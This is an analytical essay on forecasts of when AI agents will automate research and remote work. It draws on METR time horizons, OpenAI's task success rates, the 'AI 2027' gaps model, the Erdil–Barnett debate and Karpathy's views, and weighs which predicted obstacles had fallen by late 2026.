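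Companies also use agents far more than before. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI figures showing that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The later figure is about 46 hours of work every 24 hours, so agents must do much of it in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

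Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their report of 5 November found that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Because people remained in charge of the work, much of this gain came from AI assisting them rather than from agents working alone.

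Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the central claim. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. And if each employee became 12 times as productive while the company's progress only doubled, either something other than individual output must limit the pace or the employees' estimates are far too high.

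### The record on real research work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the direction. But according to the news site Help Net Security, a person had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents successfully completed.

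In November, OpenAI published updated figures, based on a revised method, that count only what agents finish on their own. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates that vary greatly by kind of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The real improvement is larger than it looks if they now give agents harder tasks, but smaller if they have learned what agents are good at.

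In September, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In his November analysis, which covered more months, he found growth, but much slower than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert benchmark scores into METR-style horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

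OpenAI and Naam can both be right. Suppose the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. METR's curve then passes through both of OpenAI's success rates for each month if the horizons are roughly these:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months here, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changes. These figures are rough because two success rates aren't enough to confirm the shape of a curve, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it. Still, the October value agrees with Naam's. Agents at OpenAI seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

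Agents also fall short when employers test them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. OpenAI's researchers credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also think they are still better than the agents at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one doubted that this would last. Work that an agent presents as finished can need substantial correction, so checking it uses up some of the time saved.

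### What a rising total can hide

Suppose a research task needs five independent abilities. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% could then come from all five improving from about 75% to 86%, or from one improving from 28% to 56% while the other four stay at 95%. A developer would have to do very different things in these two cases to raise the score further.

METR's smooth trend also doesn't rule out separate bottlenecks. If developers suddenly fixed an agent's memory, the gains would be spread over 228 tasks of many lengths and could look like one more step on a steady curve. To test for bottlenecks, someone would have to label the tasks by the abilities they require, then check whether agents start to succeed at tasks with the same label at the same time. METR publishes its data, but not such labels.

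An agent can also have a long horizon while completely lacking some ability, if the tasks never require it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too unrealistic to support conclusions about work in general, and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Among other things, few tasks require the agent to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. METR's suite thus tests planning and recovery from reversible errors, but hardly tests whether an agent remembers a promise a week later. An agent working at five times human speed finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours, so even a horizon of a full working week would not show that it can handle a task that lasts a calendar week.

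If some share of real tasks needs an ability that the agent lacks, those tasks fail at any length. Let that share be 15%, and let the rest follow METR's curve with β = 1 and a horizon of h. The overall success rate on tasks of length t is

0.85 / (1 + t/h)

The agent's 50% horizon now falls modestly, from h to 0.7h, but its 80% horizon falls from h/4 to h/16. One missing ability would therefore lower the 50% horizon only a little while making the agent much less reliable, which is roughly how results on OpenAI's real tasks differ from METR's. Unclear requests and broken tools would have the same effect, and Naam had to guess how many of the failures they cause. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to publish why its agents fail on tasks of ten or twenty minutes.

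## Forecasts that put a date on each missing ability

A success rate for a whole agent does not show which abilities the agent lacks, so some forecasters list the abilities missing from current systems, estimate when each will arrive, and combine the estimates into a date for the complete system. In 2025, researchers did this for an AI with the mental abilities of an educated adult and for an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company.

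### Ten abilities of an educated adult

People define artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many ways, which makes forecasts of it hard to compare. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a testable definition, under which an AI is an AGI if it is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult across ten broad abilities. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The tasks resemble those in human intelligence tests, and a person judges whether a system can do them.

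| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace it would pass 95 in about September 2028, but this projection is misleading because long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Unless that score rises, the total cannot go above 90, however good the other nine abilities become.

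Equal weights are also better suited to assessing general intelligence than to assessing agents. An agent that forgot everything overnight could still score 90. Planning and adapting to feedback are only two of the five parts of on-the-spot reasoning, and the list doesn't include a sense of time, a stable identity or persistent goals. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the score does not directly predict how much work AI can automate.

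### Sorting the gaps by the work they need

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, used it to make a forecast. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, do not date each gap separately. They ask what kind of advance it needs:

- Business as usual means steady research and engineering with known methods.
- A standard breakthrough is an advance on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024.
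- A paradigm shift is a change as large as the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models.

They expect business-as-usual research to close every gap except memory storage, and their main evidence is rising test scores. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a place, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%, still below the human average. GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts. Anthropic's models did this much less often, which suggests that known methods can reduce the problem.

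Some gaps may share a cause. Models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test. When the same puzzles were given as text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models' weakness probably comes from vision rather than reasoning. If so, better vision would raise two of the ten scores at once, and a forecaster who estimated separately when each gap would close would count some of the same work twice. They made a similar argument about ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which models were still below human level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on the first version of ARC-AGI.

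Their case is weaker for intuitive physics. In the IntPhys 2 test, models watch videos and judge whether the events are physically plausible, and the best model did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott would not be surprised if ordinary work fixed this, because general progress tends to improve many abilities, but they have no rising scores to support that.

They argue that memory storage needs a standard breakthrough because models stop learning when training ends. They call using a long context window in place of memory a "capability contortion" that would not work over weeks or months. Claude Opus 5.5 later improved at short series of text games with the help of stored files, which makes the need for a breakthrough less certain. A tester who accepts notes as memory could give a current agent several points where GPT-5 got none.

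Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would lose fewer than five points in total, so it would have to earn more than five of the ten points for each ability. His forecast implies at least a 50% chance that a model's memory storage score will rise from zero to above five by the end of 2028. In a later note to his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in these estimates, but he gave no new scores.

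### Seven gaps before a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built a more detailed model for the scenario *AI 2027*, with help from the forecasting company FutureSearch. They forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. People would still choose the direction of research.

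The model starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which people worked for up to eight hours each. The median person scored 0.66 in that time. The best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the highest score. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the best human would average about 1.5. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record AI scores, and the curve reached that level in 2026.

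An AI with that score would still be far from a superhuman coder, because RE-Bench tasks are small and a program scores them. The forecasters listed the remaining gaps and estimated each in months of progress at the pace of 2024. These are their medians:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: coding projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
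| Engineering complexity: codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback: vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation in the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

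Each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so developers reach them in order and the total time is the sum of the separate estimates. Each estimate covers only the work left once the earlier gaps have closed, which helps to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy.

The forecasters could use METR's data for the time horizon. Lifland's middle values are an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours when an AI masters RE-Bench, a target of about 89 hours, and a doubling time of three months. The horizon has to grow about 33-fold, which takes five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation gives 18 months because it also includes wide uncertainty and doublings that speed up or slow down.

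The other estimates depend much more on judgement. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that models would need 1 to 18 months to do as well with one attempt as they do when the best of several is kept. He thought this would get them only part of the way to handling work that is truly hard to check, so he multiplied it by 2 to 10. He then assumed that 10% to 50% of the problem would remain after the earlier gaps had closed. The AI model o3-mini combined these ranges into an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed about right to Lifland.

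Most of the dates in the list are for kinds of work, not component abilities. Planning, memory and recovery from mistakes all help an agent with month-long projects, so they fall largely within the time-horizon gap. The FutureSearch forecasters noted that planning could become the main bottleneck for work without feedback if developers reached the earlier milestones without it. The list can't show whether one weak ability would delay several of the milestones.

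### How the simulation combines the gaps

The simulation draws a length for each gap at random from its range, adds the lengths, and repeats this many times. It links the draws because if one gap takes longer than expected, the others probably will too. The ranges extend far above their medians. Lifland's feedback gap, for example, has a median of 6 months but an average of about 21. Adding several gaps like this produces some very late dates, and his 80% interval for the superhuman coder ran from 2025 to beyond 2050.

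The model then converts months of progress into calendar time, on the assumption that AI speeds up research as it improves. In simplified form:

overall pace = (pace of software progress + 1) / 2

where 1 is the 2024 pace and the second term stands for growth in computing power. Lifland's median is that a superhuman coder would make software progress 8.5 times as fast, for an overall pace of 4.75. The pace rises towards this level as the gaps close. With his median values, 42.5 months of progress then take only about 22 calendar months. The full model also assumes that growth in computing power and research staff slows from the late 2020s, and it subtracts a month or so because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

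The resulting medians were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for factors outside the model, such as wars and regulation, moved them to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

### The critics and the first revision

Dan Schwarz's team at FutureSearch used the same list but expected a longer wait. Their biggest disagreement was over feedback. If a task takes a person six months, Schwarz found it hard to imagine that developers could take much less time than that to build an AI that does it, since people might need six months to produce training examples or check the results. His team also doubted that experience with small changes to code would carry over to very large ones, and expected the cost of running models to fall about tenfold a year rather than fiftyfold. Their main candidate for an unforeseen gap was communication among agents about who does which part and how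 to put the results together. The other six gaps only partly cover this problem of joining abilities.

A computational physicist who reviewed the model's code in 2025 criticised its structure. The simulation did not use the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, because the forecasters entered their own dates for that step. The curve also depended on an assumed maximum score of about 2. Without that assumption, the best fit implied that AI had already nearly reached its limit. The estimates for the later gaps were guesses about technology that did not exist, so nobody could check them against data.

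The critic also objected to one version of the time-horizon trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a nanosecond. This matters less in the model with gaps than in Lifland and Jurkovic's other, simpler model, which only extended the trend.

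Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worked on *AI 2027*, accepted several of these points and paid the critic a $500 bounty. They agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, but they defended using judgement where data were lacking and thought a flawed model was still useful if it was the best available. The critic thought such a model should not guide important decisions. Both positions are reasonable, but the wide intervals partly support the critic, because the model can show that an early date is possible but gives little indication of which year is most likely.

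Lifland's May 2025 revision moved the median of his gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030 because he changed his mind about the pace of research. The biggest change, which added eight months, was to allow for diminishing returns, meaning that each further gain in software takes more research effort. None of the changes he listed altered his estimates for the six gaps after the time horizon.

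### From a list back to a trend

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) drops the list of gaps and extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon is long enough for an "Automated Coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. It also models computing power, staff and the effect of AI on research. The project argues that extending measured trends has probably given better predictions than intuition, and that METR's series was the best available. The project does not explain why it dropped the list. Earlier in 2025, Lifland had preferred the model with gaps because it treated the gaps explicitly.

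The forecast still includes the gaps, but as part of one uncertain number, the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. In the simpler model of April 2025, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder's horizon was 10 working years, partly because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback. Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. The two medians are more than six doublings apart, which would take about 29 months at their median doubling time of 4.5 months.

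The new model forecast the superhuman coder for about 2032, three to five years later than the simpler model had. The biggest reason was again the pace of research, which the project now expected AI to speed up much less before that point.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Agents had improved faster than either had expected. Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

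In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again and added two other ways to reach them. One extends AI companies' revenue. The other, which it prefers, extends "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These put the Automated Coder about 21 months away, in roughly May 2028. If uplift today is really 1.2, which is within the range a METR study found, the wait is 33 months.

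Kokotajlo was slightly more confident because all three methods gave similar dates. The methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible, so they leave out deliberate pauses and government limits.

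### Do new gaps keep appearing?

A list of missing abilities can include only those that people have noticed. Once an agent can write a program, its owners discover that it misjudges vague requests, and once it handles those, they may discover that it works badly with other agents. This objection matters most to forecasters who expect to wait decades, such as Ege Erdil.

A simple formula shows how much is at stake. Suppose a list has n gaps, developers close them one after another in m months each, and each closed gap has a chance q of revealing another of the same size. The average total time is then

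n × m / (1 − q)

Closing seven gaps at six months each takes 42 months if no new gaps appear. It takes 84 months if q is 0.5, and 210 months, or more than 17 years, if q is 0.8.

Lifland and Jurkovic anticipated the problem by including an allowance for anything not on the list. As a share of each forecaster's total, this allowance corresponds to a q of about 0.13 for Lifland, 0.09 for Jurkovic and 0.20 for FutureSearch, which is low for a technology that nobody has built. Lifland also set his overall date later than his model's to allow for things he might have missed, and by the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

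At least one gap may be newly noticed. In the August 2026 update, Halstead suggested that "epistemics and alignment" (roughly, whether agents judge evidence soundly and do what people intend) might become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. The April 2025 list had no separate entry for it.

Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that critics have named one supposed limit of deep learning after another for ten years, and developers have overcome them. He still takes seriously the limits on learning on the job and learning from few examples. But he thinks AI research might speed up greatly without either ability, because agents could manage very large files of notes and companies could retrain models regularly. Automated research might then solve the remaining problems faster.

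He is right that a gap on a list may not need closing, because something else can make up for it. But a record of limits overcome does not by itself refute the objection, which is that old gaps will close and new ones will appear. Estimating q would require counting both over several years, and the lists from 2025 are too recent for that.

### Asking about each ability separately

Forecasters might also get later dates if they asked people when each ability will arrive, and then how long it will take to combine them. People who are asked only about agency as a whole may think of the easy abilities and forget that the date depends on the one that takes longest to develop.

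In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast was August 2027 when he extended the trend and December 2028 when he added up the gaps. After he revised his models in May, adding up the gaps still gave a date 13 months later than extending the trend. Jurkovic's median was 2027 with either method. For Khoja and Hiscott, listing the gaps shortened the forecast, because nearly every gap looked manageable when they examined it alone. They concluded that AGI would probably come much sooner than the decade that Andrej Karpathy expected.

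The wording of a question can shift forecast dates by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The survey had no questions about individual abilities, so it doesn't show whether such questions would produce earlier or later dates. A fair test would also have to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy by having forecasters date each ability on the assumption that the others had already arrived.

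## The dispute over whether the abilities will stay apart

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then researchers at Epoch AI, recorded a conversation in 2025 about why their forecasts differed so much. They compared estimates of how long it would take for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett expected to wait about three times as long as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

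Both distinguish staying coherent over a long job from acting sensibly in a short one, so they largely agree on the composition claim. They also agree that AI may have little economic effect until it has all the necessary abilities, and a large effect soon afterwards. They disagree about how many abilities are missing and how much work each will take, and therefore about the speed claim.

### Barnett's list of fallen domains

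Barnett argued that AI had mastered one broad domain after another. It mastered games such as Go and StarCraft in the late 2010s and ordinary language in the early 2020s, and was making its way through mathematics and reasoning when he spoke. In each domain, he said, progress was fast once developers scaled up an approach that worked. If only three or four domains remain, AI would master them all in 10 to 15 years at the same pace. Agency could be next, perhaps followed by robotics.

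Barnett expected developers to fix the faults of 2025's AI agents. When he tried to get OpenAI's Operator to do routine tasks on his computer, it kept rereading the same content or failed to find the button for the next page. He thought a chatbot could probably have told him which button to click, so the model seemed to have the knowledge but not to apply it.

Records of agents making plans and carrying them out might teach models to use what they know. Erdil thought there was more than an 80% chance that a trillion tokens of such records, if someone from the future supplied them, could give existing models the agency they lack. But nobody has those records, and he did not know what they would cost to produce. Barnett suggested training models on recordings of people at work until the models succeed some of the time, then using reinforcement learning on the successful attempts. Erdil called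 this the most promising route he could see.

### Erdil's compute argument

Erdil's main reply was that the earlier successes had required an enormous increase in computing power. He put it at nine orders of magnitude in about ten years, or a billionfold, which works out at three orders of magnitude per domain. He expected slightly more than three further orders by 2030, enough for one more domain, and slower growth after that. In simplified notation:

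years needed = domains left × orders of magnitude per domain / orders of magnitude per year

If three domains are left and the past decade's pace of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year continues, this calculation gives 10 years, close to Barnett's forecast. If the pace falls to 0.3, the estimate rises to 30 years. The two men could therefore agree on the number of missing domains and still make forecasts 20 years apart.

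Erdil also suspected that more abilities were missing than Barnett thought, because closing one gap tends to expose another. He gave the example of questions Yann LeCun used to ask language models about what would happen if someone moved one object on top of another. Models became good at answering such questions, but the economy did not change much.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that the things people do most easily are often the hardest to get a machine to do. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* gives the usual explanation, which is that evolution made people very good at things like moving around, so engineers struggle to match them. Evolution didn't prepare people to multiply large numbers or shift mountains of earth, so calculators and bulldozers easily outperform them.

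Erdil draws a rough test from this. If people vary enormously in a skill, evolution probably did not optimise it, and machines should be able to overtake us. Taking chess programs from club player to world champion level required about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. People differ far less in how much food they need to survive. Most people can assemble flat-pack furniture or change a simple plan when something goes wrong, so by this test those skills should be hard to automate. They are also easy to overlook, because employers mostly test for skills that vary between applicants.

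Erdil gave the example of a puzzle by Colin Fraser, who studies the limitations of language models. A folder contains 16 numbered files, and one of them holds a password. If a file is empty, so are all the files with lower numbers. Opening a file costs a dollar. The password must be in the last file, because if that one were empty, they all would be. Reasoning models opened files at random until they found the password. The puzzle is short, so a failure of long-term memory can't explain the models' behavior, and Erdil concluded that agency and long-run coherence are different abilities.

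Erdil's test has at least one large exception. Nearly every adult can hold a fluent conversation, so language should have been among the last domains AI mastered, but AI mastered it before advanced mathematics. Erdil accepts that counterexamples exist and claims only a tendency. His argument also shares a weakness with Mumford's argument from child development, since developers don't have to produce an ability the way nature did.

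### From chip sales to a date

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work, and a 30% chance that it happens within ten. His estimate for a similar milestone had been 40 years in November 2023 and about 30 in the conversation with Barnett. Barnett asked why someone who keeps revising in one direction doesn't move straight to the estimate he is heading toward, and Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to show a bias.

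No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil extrapolated the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia instead. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do from home. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its rate at the time, it would reach that level in seven to eight years. He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since then, after adjusting for inflation.

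The date depends heavily on how sharply growth slows. Reaching $20 trillion takes roughly seven doublings, which would take seven years at one a year. If the growth rate falls by a fraction s with each doubling, the wait in years is

1 + 1/(1 − s) + 1/(1 − s)² + … + 1/(1 − s)⁶

Erdil assumed that s is about 0.3, which gives 26 years in this rough version. His claim that any slowdown would lead to a wait of several decades seems too strong, because the formula gives about 15 years if s is 0.2 and about 10 if it is 0.1.

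The expected slowdown in growth had not happened by mid-2026. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July, 106% more than a year earlier. One year of such growth doesn't refute a forecast about the 2030s.

Erdil's second calculation compared chips with brains. He argued that computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more practical. Computers are billions of times faster at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research that involves searching and using tools. He therefore assumed that automating all remote work would take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who now do it. On his figures, all the world's brains had about 2,000 times the computing power of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times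 the computing power of those brains.

METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, which fits the first part of this argument. The second part is much less certain, and Erdil himself says it is unclear whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do.

### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He did not calculate this timeline. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but said they could not yet replace an employee or an intern. He said they lacked intelligence, could not handle enough kinds of input, could not operate a computer properly and had no continual learning. According to Fortune (2025),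 he also warned that many companies exaggerate what their agents can do.

Karpathy gave no separate estimate for any of these gaps. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years, and the problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, so he said "it just feels like a decade to me".

His experience also shows how one missing ability can block others. Years earlier, at OpenAI, he had worked on an agent that used web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It learned almost nothing because random clicking rarely earned a reward. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which can already interpret much of what is on a page. Without that ability, more work on clicking would not have helped the early agent much.

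Within months, Karpathy had changed his view of coding agents. He thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, according to The Decoder. In February he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). He credited better models that stayed coherent and persisted through long tasks. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* gives his example of a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. Three months earlier, it would have taken him a weekend.

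Those remarks are about programming, however. They do not show that agents can now learn on the job, which was on his October list.

### The case for a few years

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why its author, in 2026, raised their estimate of the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Agents had become able to complete very large software tasks when the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. The author expected 50% time horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026.

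One reader replied that even a conservative extrapolation of time horizons suggested AI would strictly outperform people on virtual projects in two to four years, and match them somewhat earlier. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project holds a similar view. But the reader also thought that agents did well on the longest tasks mainly because those tasks are easy to split up and delegate, so a large team of people who each knew little about the project could do them too. The reader expected agents to do worse on work that requires someone to understand the whole project.

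Current methods can produce that understanding only if training carries over from one kind of work to another. Soon after their debate, Barnett and Erdil agreed on a way to achieve this. Both joined Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, as Fortune reported. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks produces abilities that break down in unfamiliar settings. They compared this with language models before GPT-3, which needed special training for each task, and proposed training on a very wide range of environments.

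In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel takes this kind of training as a sign that models are still far from learning on the job as people do. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments for skills such as using a web browser or Excel, and he argues that this effort would soon be pointless if models were about to learn that way. Epoch AI makes a similar argument from this spending. In both cases the spending is only weak evidence, because a company may want to sell an Excel agent before a better learner arrives.

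More realistic environments may also speed up progress less than their builders hope. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that a sudden improvement in the quality of these environments is unlikely to push progress above its existing trend.

### Which obstacles fell

Several of the obstacles that people named in 2025 can be compared with later results:

| Obstacle | Who named it | Record by late 2026 |
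|---|---|---|
| Losing track of a long piece of work | Barnett | Much reduced in software, where METR's 50% horizon passed 16 hours |
| Failing at games without a known walkthrough | Erdil | Much reduced in short text games, where Claude Opus 5.5 with files improved about as much as top human players |
| No continual learning | Karpathy | Most deployed agents still have fixed weights, and the best system finished fewer than a quarter of chains of five professional assignments |
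| Poor practical judgement | Erdil | Still a problem, since shop agents needed help from people and fell for bad deals |

The second row comes close to what Erdil said would change his mind. He wanted to see a clear, rapid trend on an agency test he could trust, and thought that success at unfamiliar Pokémon games would sway him more than revenue growth would. The text games were also unfamiliar to the agents, but the trials were short.

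The compute argument did less well. If long software tasks count as a domain, AI systems began to handle them within about a year of the conversation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. That is about half an order of magnitude a year, far short of three.

But Barnett had said in the conversation that companies were then spending less than a tenth as much on reinforcement learning as on the first stage of training, and perhaps only a hundredth. Companies could therefore increase computing power for reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power. The rule of three orders of magnitude per domain could still be right for reinforcement learning, but then total computing power would be a poor guide to when AI will master the next domain.

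Some of the forecasts are too vague to score. Erdil expected AI to master another ability on the level of mathematics before 2030, and guessed that it would probably not be agency but might be performance over long contexts. Completing a two-day software task could count as agency, which would make his guess wrong, or as long-context performance, which would make it right. Barnett suggested that AI might master agency next, but he also gave no threshold. Karpathy's ten-year forecast has years left, and he did not say what agents should be able to do halfway through.

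A sceptic in a 2025 online discussion gave a clearer test, agreeing to accept much earlier dates if time horizons on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours. The horizons METR measured passed that range in early 2026. But OpenAI's results on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of only about two hours in October 2026, so whether the test has been met depends on which tasks count as realistic.

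### Is progress slower where tasks need more agency?

The same sceptic proposed a general rule that the more agency a task requires, the more slowly language models improve at it. The sceptic cited METR's comparison across domains, which found exponential growth in many of them. But more agentic domains were generally years behind, and self-driving improved much more slowly than the rest.

A domain can be behind others without improving more slowly. METR's horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a difference of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer use would stay about three to four years behind if both horizons doubled every seven months, and about two years behind if both doubled every four months. The rule requires the gap to widen, which a comparison at one date can't show.

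Self-driving is a better example because it progressed more slowly. But it also differs from software in ways that have little to do with agency. A car has to interpret camera images in real time, and a mistake can kill someone, whereas a programmer can undo a bad edit. Perception is also part of the difficulty in visual computer use.

Other cases contradict the rule. Chess programs pursue a goal through dozens of moves against an opponent who tries to stop them, and they beat the best human players in the 1990s. Large software tasks require an agent to plan, use tools and recover from errors, yet they are among the areas where AI has improved fastest. In both areas, a program can easily check the result, and the agent can practise as often as its developers can afford.

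How easily a program can check success therefore seems a better guide to the pace than how much agency a task requires. According to 80,000 Hours, many people in the industry hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, and forecast timelines lengthened during 2025 when it carried over less than they expected. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, while Karpathy and others found coding agents newly reliable.

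Hard-to-check jobs such as shopkeeping often also need a lot of agency, so the two explanations are difficult to separate. A fair test would compare jobs that are equally easy to check but need different amounts of agency, such as fixing 50 unrelated bugs and rebuilding one program in 50 dependent steps. If agents improved more slowly on the second job over several generations of models, that would support the sceptic's rule.
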